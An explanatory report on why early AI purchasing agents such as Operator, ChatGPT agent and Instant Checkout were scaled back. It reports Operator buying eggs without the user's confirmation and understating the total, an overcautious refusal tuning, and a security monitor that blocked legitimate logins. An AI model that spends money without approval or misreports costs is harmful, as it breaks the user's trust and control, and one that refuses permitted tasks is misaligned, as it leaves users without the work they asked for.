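# Why early deployments of AI purchasing agents were scaled back

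## What a purchasing agent does and how a deployment can be scaled back

A purchasing agent is an AI system that carries out part or all of a purchase for a person, up to placing the order. AI companies and retailers began releasing these agents to the public in early 2025, and within about a year several had disappeared, lost functions or been blocked by retailers. The best-known case is Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025 and dropped in March 2026.

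Although early deployments were scaled back, companies still offer purchasing agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) describes Meta, OpenAI and other companies rolling out shopping agents ahead of the holiday season, while some retail sites accept them and others, including Amazon, block them. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) also reports that retailers decide whether to admit agents, which can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it.

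Some early purchasing agents may have been scaled back because they were bad at shopping. Others carried out so little of the purchase that they had few chances to get anything wrong, so poor performance cannot be the main reason. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what an online order involves.

### One order, stage by stage

Suppose that on a Tuesday a person asks for a white electric kettle that costs no more than $40 and arrives by Friday.

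The system first has to turn the sentence into conditions on the product, colour, maximum price and date. The buyer did not say whether the $40 includes tax and delivery, and no instruction covers everything a buyer cares about. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives the example of an agent that follows its instructions fully but books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

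Next the system finds candidate kettles and checks that the white one is in stock. The product data may come from the merchant's data feed or a copy of its web pages, and either can be out of date. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, a March 2026 commentary by the analyst firm, calls inventory management "disastrously absent" from the early plans for selling through chatbots, which sometimes showed shoppers sold-out items.

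The system then adds the item to the cart, enters the address, selects a delivery option and gets the tax. In the United States, sales tax and delivery options depend on where the parcel goes, so the system often cannot confirm that the order meets the $40 limit or the Friday deadline until it has entered an address. The tests in OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a guide for merchants connecting to ChatGPT, require the merchant's system to return shipping options and tax totals once it has a valid address, and to recompute the total when the buyer picks a different delivery option.

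An agent can rarely work out the total from what a shop publishes, according to de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026). In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, they assessed 330 merchants with online stores by fixed rules and could determine the all-in total at 18. An agent that went further into a checkout form might have learned more, but the result suggests that agents would find it difficult to keep to a hard budget using the product page alone.

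Payment comes next, followed by the merchant's confirmation, a message that the shop has accepted the order. "Confirmation" can also refer to buyer approval, a step at which the person must confirm an order before the agent places it. Delivery and any return come last.

An agent can do nearly all of this correctly and still buy nothing. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday online tasks, includes a trace in which the agent chose a cleanser and a serum, put both in the cart for a subtotal of $46, and opened the checkout page. After 27 turns, it began filling in the form, but the run ended while it was typing the street address, so the shop never received an order.

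### Three types of product

Companies have sold three rather different things under the name of AI shopping.

A browser agent operates ordinary websites by reading pages and clicking, as a person would. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) describes a repeating loop in which the agent captures the current state of the page, analyses its content and controls, and selects the action most likely to advance the task. Each action affects the ones after it, so small error rates compound. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a 30-step purchase only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Real agents do sometimes recover. In one shopping task in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent called Fara typed garbled searches, then went back to the home page and found the product another way, taking 13 actions where 9 would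 have been enough.

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a browser agent in its shopping app. According to Amazon, the customer taps a button for a product that another brand sells, then confirms the address, tax, shipping fees and payment method. The agent then completes the checkout on the brand's website.

In-chat checkout lets a user complete a purchase inside a chatbot, which sends the order to the merchant through a software connection. Instant Checkout worked this way, so no software had to click through a shop's pages. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details; ChatGPT passed these to the merchant, which accepted or declined the order and, if it accepted, took the payment and shipped the goods. The messages followed a commerce protocol, a published set of formats that AI systems and merchants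 use to exchange product data, orders and payment permission.

In the remaining type, the chatbot helps the buyer choose a product, then sends the buyer to the merchant's own site or app to pay. ChatGPT has worked mainly this way since the change OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026).

The table applies the kettle example to all three. Its last column gives the usual position under US law and the merchants' agreements, which leave many questions unsettled.

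| Stage | Browser agent | In-chat checkout | Merchant's own checkout | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and search | Agent | Chatbot | Chatbot | Unsettled between buyer and AI company, unless the buyer saw and approved the error |
| Stock and variant | Agent reads the shop's page | Chatbot shows merchant's data; merchant accepts or declines | Buyer checks the shop's page | Merchant, if it sends something other than what it agreed to sell |
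| Cart | Agent | Chatbot, from the buyer's choice | Buyer | Unsettled if the agent erred; otherwise the buyer |
| Address, shipping, tax | Agent fills in the form; site calculates | Buyer confirms; merchant's system calculates | Buyer fills in the form; site calculates | Merchant for the tax; whoever entered the address for the address |
| Payment | Agent submits the buyer's details | Chatbot passes on a payment permission; merchant charges | Buyer pays | Usually the buyer, as against the bank |
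| Confirmation | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant, once it accepts the order |
| Delivery and returns | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant |

Forrester points out that the industry calls all of this "agentic commerce" although most of it involves too little autonomy to deserve the name. The degree of autonomy affects the risks. A browser agent can misread a colour menu and order the wrong kettle with nobody watching. With in-chat checkout, the buyer sees the item and the price before paying, and the remaining risks lie mostly in the data and the connection. The withdrawal of an in-chat checkout is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems can operate a shop's website.

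### Who pays when the wrong kettle arrives

Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. payment facilitator* defines the merchant of record as the business that takes legal and financial responsibility for a sale, including tax and disputes. In all three product types, this is normally the shop. OpenAI's guide tells merchants that their name will appear on the customer's card statement and that they must handle refunds. The same is true of Buy for Me. 9to5Mac notes that these purchases feel like Amazon transactions but technically are not.

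If the shop will not refund a purchase, the buyer can ask their bank or card company to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. CFPB's *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, advises buyers to report a billing error within 60 days of the charge appearing on their statement. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* explains that billing errors under Regulation Z, a federal rule, include charges for goods that the buyer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

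Suppose the agent ordered a black kettle by mistake. The shop delivered what the order specified, so the buyer's complaint is properly against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers that dispute unresolved in US law and expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user asked for and what records exist. For Britain, *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) approaches the question through consent and the identity checks that banks must run on payers. Instead of pursuing the agent's company, the buyer can more easily tell the card company that the kettle was not as agreed. Goodwin warns that in practice the merchant then bears the loss, and that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties from their payment processors. A shop can therefore have a sound reason to refuse agents even if they seldom make mistakes.

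### Four ways to scale back

"Scaled back" can refer to four kinds of event.

The simplest way to scale back a deployment is to withdraw the product. A company can also keep the product but reduce what it does. One decision can do both. When OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, ChatGPT stopped taking orders but continued to find and compare products. Descriptions at the time therefore varied. Forrester wrote that OpenAI had "nixed" the feature, but noted that OpenAI had used the words "temporary" and "scale back" in a statement to the news site The Information.

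A company may instead keep the function and add buyer approval or spending limits. Other companies involved in a purchase can also impose such conditions. According to Goodwin, Visa requires firms that let users order through AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. Walmart opened its site to outside agents in October 2026 with updated agent terms and an agent profile feature. James (2026), in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, presents these as measures for transparency and customer control. Requiring approval counts as scaling back only if the agent previously had more freedom, which was not the case with Instant Checkout because it asked for the buyer's confirmation from its first day.

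The last kind is exclusion by retailers, which can reduce what an agent is able to do even when the AI company changes nothing. Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it entirely. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Goswami (2026) notes in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed the same assistant.

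Some sites exclude purchasing agents less deliberately. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchant sites with two programs that told each site they were automated and who operated them. At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither program could read the home page. The share was 29% among retail sites and 43% among the 35 travel sites. Many of those barriers probably predate shopping agents and exist to stop all bots, but they also stop agents that identify themselves.

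### Four explanations and what each predicts

Why did the companies retreat? There are four main candidates, and they predict different things.

If the cause was technical failure, the records should show wrong or incomplete orders, such as black kettles, totals above $40, or carts that the software filled but never paid for. Incomplete orders are harder to interpret than wrong ones. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a paper on training web agents, includes a manual inspection of 100 failed runs on live websites. Access and site problems, such as pages that did not load and puzzles that screen out software, accounted for 51 of them. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning, such as overlooking one of a shopper's requirements on price, colour and size, and 13 came from errors in handling the page. These were research models, and commercial agents might fail for a different mix of reasons. *Where Did It Go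 Wrong?* describes a booking task that an agent failed because of a built-in safeguard, not a lack of ability.

If lack of trust were the cause, buyers would stop at payment even when the system worked. The usual measure is the conversion rate, the share of people shown or visiting a product who buy it. If 1,000 people see the kettle and 20 buy it, the rate is 2%. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) cites a Wired interview in which Walmart's Daniel Danker said conversion was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those where the shopper clicked through to Walmart's site. Danker's explanation was that customers disliked buying one item at a time and feared receiving five boxes instead of one. A low conversion rate alone therefore can't establish whether people doubted the AI or simply disliked the checkout.

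The merchant-integration explanation is that few shops were connected or willing. OpenAI announced at launch that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". Forrester reports that The Information had counted a dozen live by March 2026. Shopify had put the number nearer 30 a month earlier. Both counts fit this explanation, though a shortage of buyers could also have kept shops away. Technical obstacles and unwillingness are separate problems. One executive told Modern Retail that the feature would need real-time stock, coupons and links to the retailer's loyalty program. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana said that retailers want to show the buyer their other products and do not want to hand their customers to someone else, which no software connection would change.

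Finally, if commercial interest is the cause, a company would be expected to move toward better-paid business such as advertising, even if orders go through without trouble. At launch, OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on completed purchases, charged users nothing and described its product results as unsponsored. In March 2026 it said that the first version of Instant Checkout had not given merchants enough flexibility and that it would concentrate on product discovery instead. A company might make that move because it planned to earn more from recommendations than from sales, or because merchants had refused to cooperate, and only the revenue figures would show which.

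The explanations can also reinforce one another. Shops may stay out because liability is unclear, buyers may then go elsewhere because the selection is thin, and the resulting low sales leave the AI company with little fee income to lose by scaling back.

### Why the evidence is thin

Researchers could tell whether an agent chose the wrong product or the buyer got nervous if they had order logs showing each request, the contents of the cart, the point at which the order stopped and any later refund. Companies publish very few such logs. When Modern Retail asked several retailers about their results in March 2026, the Lowe's executive declined to share numbers, and Instacart would say only that a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents. More data is available from benchmarks, but these test agents on set tasks and seldom include the products that companies withdrew.

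Much of the reporting also relies on anonymous sources. The Information's account of why OpenAI changed course drew on one person familiar with the project, and the executive who listed the missing features for Modern Retail spoke anonymously.

Those who do speak on the record often have something to sell. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports on a conference panel drawn largely from firms offering commerce, identity or security products. One panelist, Melissa Bridgeford, said that ChatGPT recommends specific products only 9% of the time when a user asks about a type of product. She runs a company that makes a rival shopping agent, though her figure may be accurate. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also work at a company, Evolutionairy AI, but they describe their method in detail and state that their pilot does not validate the scores. Statements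 against a company's own interest deserve more weight. Stripe, which built the protocol behind Instant Checkout with OpenAI, conceded in its February 2026 annual letter, quoted by Forrester, that agentic commerce had been "overhyped too early in some corners".

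## The first browser agents that could buy, January to August 2025

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent for errands such as filling in forms, booking tables and ordering groceries. OpenAI called it a research preview, an early version released partly to learn from users. At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) describes the launch demonstration, in which a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it from Instacart, a grocery delivery service.

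In principle, shops did not have to build anything for Operator, but OpenAI still announced collaborations with Instacart, DoorDash, StubHub and other companies. Daniel Danker, then Instacart's chief product officer, said Operator made ordering groceries "incredibly easy". He later moved to Walmart and gave the discouraging conversion figure for Instant Checkout.

### From screenshot to click

Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and the user could watch it work. Its model combined the image recognition of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model worked from the pixels on the screen and acted through a virtual mouse and keyboard.

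To buy the white kettle from the earlier example, the system would first take a screenshot of the shop's home page and pass it to the model. The model would write out its reasoning about that screenshot and any earlier ones, then choose an action, such as clicking the search box. The browser would perform the click, and the system would take a new screenshot. The model would check it, type "white electric kettle", and receive another screenshot. This cycle would continue until the model judged that the task was complete or that it needed the user to step in.

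OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over the browser at login pages, payment forms and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep software out). OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) states that the system took no screenshots while the user typed passwords or card numbers. Operator resumed work once the user handed back control. It also had to ask for approval before submitting an order. It required close supervision on email and financial sites, and it declined banking transactions.

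Whether buyers got to approve a purchase depended heavily on the model's own behaviour. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. OpenAI told the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. Such an instruction is weaker than a lock on the payment button, because a model can fail to follow it.

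### The scores at launch

OpenAI published Operator's task success rate on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Short tasks on live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps | 87.0% | 87.0% | Not given |
| WebArena | Tasks on private copies of typical sites, including a shop, a store's management pages and a forum | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
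| OSWorld | Tasks across a whole computer running Ubuntu, Windows or macOS | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

In a sample web task, the model had to take a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and report its score. In a sample OSWorld task, it had to download a course's lecture slides into a folder. None of the three benchmarks tested whether an agent could spend a real person's money correctly. The model scored highest on WebVoyager, but OpenAI itself described most of that benchmark's tasks as relatively simple.

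OpenAI also had Operator repeat a handful of tasks ten times each, which is a more relevant test for shoppers. Operator succeeded nine times at finding a deal on a particular soda at Target, picking the watermelon flavour and checking whether it was gluten-free. Searching the property site Redfin for a townhouse that met limits on price, size, bedrooms, bathrooms and energy efficiency worked three times.

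The wording of a request could matter as much as the task. Operator found a suitable London concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the user gave exact hours and pointed it to the site's filters, but in only three of ten with a vaguer version of the same request. Few shoppers would know to mention the filters. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

Even a 90% success rate is modest for something people do every week. If attempts were independent, an agent with that rate would get five orders in a row right only about 59% of the time. An agent's consistency, the chance that it succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task, can therefore be much lower than its task success rate.

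### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The best-known Operator purchase happened within weeks of the launch, and the user had not asked for it. The technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had given Operator his address and had only asked it to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery.

Fowler logged in to his grocery delivery accounts, which had his credit cards on file, so that Operator could search. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

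Operator had ordered a dozen large white eggs for $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and a 25-cent bag fee brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees. Operator declined an Instacart membership. The eggs arrived at Fowler's door.

OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. "We're actively examining why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations," it said in a statement. It added that it had begun to tighten confirmation requirements and improve detection of ambiguous requests, where the model should ask the user first.

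The word "occasionally" matches OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published on launch day, describes testing the model on 607 tasks involving risky actions. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it and failed to ask in about 8%. OpenAI therefore knew when it released Operator that it would sometimes act without permission, although the tasks covered 20 categories of action, so the 8% is not specific to purchases.

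OpenAI had also tested how often the model would err without safeguards. On 100 requests typical of what OpenAI expected from users, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could undo eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including a wrong item in a food delivery order. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation removed about 90% of the risk from such mistakes, but this protection is lost whenever the model fails to ask.

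The egg order also exposed a gap in the design. OpenAI required the user to take over when a site asked for a card number, but Instacart already had Fowler's card and did not need to ask. Once he had logged in, the confirmation was the main remaining safeguard against an unwanted charge.

One egg order doesn't show how often this happened. Fowler's other tests that week, also anecdotes, gave mixed results. Operator booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but got a date wrong on a calendar. When he asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and reported a plan at $13 a month that was actually $13 a month cheaper than his current one. When he asked for the full price, it gave the right total and found in the small print that the price would later rise by $16.

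### A harder test on live websites

In April 2025, Xue, Qi and colleagues published a more systematic test in *An Illusion of Progress?* They suspected that high scores on the WebVoyager benchmark overstated what browser agents could do, so they built a new one, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

Many of the tasks came from Mind2Web, an older collection written by crowdworkers. When the researchers checked 650 of the old tasks, 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions, which shows how quickly websites change. They rewrote some tasks, added new ones and sorted the final set by the number of steps a person needed. Easy tasks took up to five steps and hard ones at least eleven. Each agent started on the right website, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and another person settled disagreements.

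Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Computer Use agent with Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%, and three of them did slightly worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Every agent succeeded less often on longer tasks. The average success rate of the six agents fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks. A complete purchase, with a search, filters, a cart and a checkout form, would usually be one of the longer tasks.

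Mistakes with filters or sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. It often overlooked limits on numbers and dates or entered the wrong range. The kettle order has both kinds of limit, a price of at most $40 and delivery by Friday. Operator was also slow. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks lasted up to 44 minutes. The extra steps were partly useful, because Operator rechecked the requirements and corrected missing filters more often than its rivals did.

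Xue and colleagues gave two main reasons for calling the earlier results inflated. The first was that WebVoyager's tasks were too easy. They covered only 15 websites, and a crude program that typed a query into Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. The same program solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

The second problem was that WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model, could accept an agent's false claim of success. On the runs in this study, it agreed with human judges only about 74% to 79% of the time, depending on which model did the judging. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had used this judge to report a WebVoyager score close to 90%. Browser Use scored 30% on the new tasks with human judges.

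The argument is strong for Browser Use and less complete for Operator. Operator's scores of 87% and 61.3% come from two different sets of tasks, and harder tasks lower scores even if the easier ones were graded fairly. The claim that 87% overstated Operator's general ability is well supported, but how much it did so is uncertain.

Even 61.3% may have been too high a forecast for shoppers, because Online-Mind2Web left out sites with strong protection against bots. That made sense for a test of navigation, but shoppers may want to buy from those sites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that when an agent fails on a live site, it is hard to separate the agent's own shortcomings from the site's barriers and missing information. Excluding protected sites avoided some of the barriers, but information could still be missing from the sites that remained.

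Later runs on the same benchmark show how much results depend on the software around a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an October evaluation project, tested 12 models in two such set-ups. The best combination, SeeAct with OpenAI's newer GPT-5, scored 42.3%, well above SeeAct's 30.7% in April but still below Operator's score with an older model. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 for the benchmark, or about 57 cents a task, while Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% and cost $1,577, or about $5.26 a task.

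All the scores in this section come from 2024 and 2025 models that their makers have since replaced several times. The scores help explain why the first products struggled, but they don't show what browser agents could do by late 2026.

### ChatGPT agent and the cupcakes

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. On July 17, it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. The new agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text browser for reading, and a terminal for running code.

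OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that many of the requests people had given Operator were better suited to deep research, so some early users had wanted information more than action. One of OpenAI's sample requests still asked the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent had to ask permission before buying anything.

OpenAI announced on the same day that it would close the separate Operator website within weeks. It merged the agent's browsing functions into ChatGPT and extended access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Plus users could make 40 requests a month and Pro users 400.

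The agent was still slow. Isa Fulford, the project's research lead, told Wired that an order for a large number of cupcakes had taken almost an hour. Futurism's *Double Agent* reports that Fulford had not wanted to do the job and still found this "easier than me doing it myself". PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* adds that the request was very specific and that OpenAI put typical tasks at 10 to 15 minutes. An hour matters less if the user can leave the agent alone, but the user has to stay nearby if it stops to ask for a password or an approval.

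The journalist Timothy B. Lee ran one of the few tests that compare both products on the same errand. In June 2025, he asked Operator to fill an online cart from a picture of a 16-item shopping list. Operator read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15", left out the Cheerios and added several things that were not on the list. After Lee corrected these mistakes, it put 13 of the 16 items in the cart. He repeated the errand in July with the new product, which got 15 items and missed only the onions (Lee, 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*).

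### Errors of the model, the site and the safeguards

Lee's two trips suggest that some of these errors were temporary. Misreading a list and missing a minus sign are failures of perception, which should become less common with a stronger model. Lee saw a clear improvement within a month, though from a single shopping list. A stronger model should also make fewer filter errors and forget fewer price limits. It should miss fewer confirmations too, at least as long as the safeguard depends on the model to ask for confirmation.

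Other delays came from the websites. In *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, a Tom's Guide tester asked ChatGPT agent to find the best-rated pizza place in town and order from it. The agent got stuck on cookie notices and menus, selected a kebab van, switched to Papa John's and moved repeatedly between delivery sites before it reached the point of ordering. These delays came partly from the model, since a better one would handle a cookie notice more easily. But no model can read a fee that the shop has not yet shown, and one that follows a site's rules can't buy from a shop that bans all agents. Soper and Day (2025), in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, note that retailers never designed their websites to hand purchasing authority to third parties, and that Amazon did not permit autonomous shopping on its site.

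OpenAI's own safeguards caused other failures. In Lee's July test, the agent gave up after six minutes because it could not log in to the grocery chain Harris Teeter. Harris Teeter belongs to Kroger and uses a login page on Kroger's website, and an OpenAI security monitor had flagged that page as irrelevant to the request. When Lee explicitly asked the agent to log in, it continued and placed the order. The monitor also interfered when Lee sent a photo of a faulty Philips smart bulb and asked for a replacement from Amazon, flagging that the user had never asked to visit Amazon.

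OpenAI's monitor appears to have been meant to stop outsiders from tricking the agent into revealing private data or sending money, for example through prompt injection. But it could also prevent a capable agent from completing a legitimate purchase. A benchmark would probably record this as one more failed task, although a stronger shopping model behind the same monitor would have faced the same obstacle.

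The system card shows a similar trade-off in the first Operator, which OpenAI had tuned to err on the side of refusing requests. On a standard set of tests for ChatGPT, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o. The tests used ordinary chatbot questions, not purchases, but the results suggest that the first agent readily turned down acceptable requests.

Approval and login steps also took time when they worked as intended. Fowler considered the constant pauses for information one of Operator's biggest limitations. Futurism reports early complaints that Operator was sluggish and sometimes asked for help with things it should have managed alone. Only the unnecessary requests for help were clearly the model's fault, since any agent that isn't allowed to see a password must stop at the login page, however intelligent it is. Removing the pauses would have made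 Operator faster, but it could also have led to more purchases like the egg order, which Operator placed without pausing.

Lee objected that a shopping list leaves out preferences that even a flawless agent would need, such as which brand of peanut butter the buyer likes and whether saving a dollar is worth taking the generic one. Users could write these down, but Lee expected most to find it easier to pick the items themselves. More capable models might learn such preferences from past orders. But in 2025, choosing groceries on a shop's own site was already quick, and an agent had to be better than that to be worth using.

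### Falling use and the end of agent mode

The limited figures on later use suggest that most people who tried ChatGPT agent did not keep using it. In early 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the agent had peaked at four million weekly users around its launch. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users and about 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users overall. OpenAI had hoped for 10% of all weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than one million. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

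The usage figures come from one person with knowledge of the project, who said that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also lists speed, reliability and security as problems, and describes a shift toward specialised tools such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The figures cover every use of the agent, from spreadsheets to dinner parties, and do not measure how many people tried to buy something. A peak at launch also includes people who were only curious. The decline is therefore good evidence that demand for the product as a whole was weak, but it does little to show that failed purchases were the cause.

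By September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* stated that the agent was no longer available and the Operator website was closed, and directed users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. Some users initially lost functions in the change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but, unlike agent mode, could not hand over the browser for a login. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that on August 25, 2026, Work's browser began supporting logins on some websites for Plus and Pro users, and that Work would ask for confirmation before completing a payment.

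## How OpenAI's Instant Checkout worked, September 2025

On September 29, 2025, about ten weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that did not need a browser. It added a "Buy" button to some of the products that ChatGPT recommended. Orders went to shops through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The ACP *Introduction* explains that an agent could buy through a fixed set of messages instead of navigating a website.

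OpenAI and Stripe made the protocol open source so rival chatbots and payment companies could use it. Michelle Fradin, a product lead for ChatGPT, argued that merchants would benefit if connecting to several AI platforms took less work, as Goldman reports in *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping* (2025). Google later launched a competing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol.

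### From product feed to delivery

Suppose a shop sells a suitable white kettle for $31 (kettle prices here are illustrative). The shop first had to send OpenAI a product feed, a structured file listing its goods with their descriptions, prices and availability. OpenAI indexed this file for ChatGPT's searches and accepted updates every 15 minutes, according to *Implement the OpenAI module*, a guide from commercetools, which makes software for online shops.

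When the buyer decided to order the kettle, ChatGPT sent the shop's server a request to open a checkout session, a record of the order that the shop kept up to date. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out what each message had to contain. This first request gave the kettle's product number and the quantity, and could include the buyer's name and address. The server returned the price and any shipping options, or an error message if the kettle had sold out since the last feed update.

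Once the shop had an address, it could work out the full cost. Say the tax is $2.50, delivery by Friday costs $5 and next-day delivery costs $9. The total with the cheaper option is $38.50. If the buyer switched to next-day delivery, ChatGPT would send an update and the shop would return a new total of $42.50, which is over the buyer's $40 limit.

The shop calculated the total each time, so the language model never had to find the fees on a checkout page. This would probably have prevented Operator's mistake about the cost of the eggs.

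Once the buyer had confirmed the details, ChatGPT sent the shop a final request with a payment token. The shop could still refuse the order, for example because the card payment had failed or because the buyer had to sign in or pass an extra identity check with the bank. If the shop accepted, it charged the buyer, created the order and returned an order number and a link.

Each request also had a unique key. If the connection dropped and ChatGPT sent the same request again, the shop could recognise the repeat and avoid shipping the order twice.

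After the sale, the shop sent ChatGPT updates about the order. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* lists the possible states, including confirmed, shipped, cancelled and held for manual review. The shop also had to report any refunds.

### A payment token for one shop and one amount

The buyer could pay with a card already on file with OpenAI or add another. ChatGPT used a Shared Payment Token instead of giving the merchant the card number. Stripe issued the token as a temporary permission to charge the card, limited to that merchant and the total of that cart.

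According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token had a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the AI company could cancel it. The shop could see limited information, such as the card's last four digits. Stripe could also supply risk scores, including the likelihood that the card was stolen or that a bot was using it.

The token let the shop charge up to $38.50 for the kettle, and no other shop could use it. This was a stronger safeguard than Operator had when it bought the eggs with Fowler's stored card.

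The token did not ensure that the buyer got the right product. If ChatGPT had recommended a black kettle at the same price and the buyer had confirmed without noticing the mistake, the payment would still have gone through.

### The person pressed the button

OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a "digital personal shopper", but the customer still made most of the decisions. ChatGPT interpreted the request, chose which products to show and passed messages to the shop. The customer picked a product, confirmed the details and pressed the button to buy it. Like Forrester, The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* objected to the label "agentic commerce" for this reason.

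This design prevented many of the errors that browser agents had made. ChatGPT could not get stuck on a cookie notice or set a filter incorrectly on a shop's website. It could still overlook a price limit or a deadline when recommending products, but the buyer could notice the mistake before paying.

The approval step was part of ChatGPT, not the protocol. The final request to the shop contained the payment token and the buyer's contact details, but no proof that a person had read the order. Another AI company could in principle have sent the same messages without asking the buyer to approve the order. Signed purchase mandates, a different approach from the same period, were meant to give shops a record of what the buyer had authorised.

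### More work for the shops

OpenAI advertised that merchants already using Stripe could enable these payments with "as little as one line of code". Merchants also needed software to open, update and complete checkout sessions and to report on orders, and this software had to pass OpenAI's tests. To have their products appear with a "Buy" button, merchants had to apply to OpenAI separately, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website.

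Small mistakes are easy to make in such a connection, and the documentation itself contains some. One sample response in OpenAI's specification gives the tax as 30 in one place and "0.30" in another, although both fields should hold a whole number of cents. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*, a request for two different products gets a reply that lists only one. A programmer would probably notice these errors, but similar ones in a live shop could produce a wrong total or an incomplete order, no matter how good the language model was.

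Fradin told Goldman that the best way for merchants to get their products chosen was to supply the most detailed and current information about them. Some brands were giving OpenAI more detail than they published on their own sites.

A buyer's approval offers little protection against an inaccurate description. Fran Hurst, a jewellery maker who sells on Etsy, uses vintage components in some of her pieces. In Modern Retail's *How Etsy sellers feel about the new ChatGPT checkout integration* (2025), she complains that AI consistently calls those pieces vintage jewellery. A customer who trusted that description could approve the order, pay the correct price and receive something different from what they thought they had bought.

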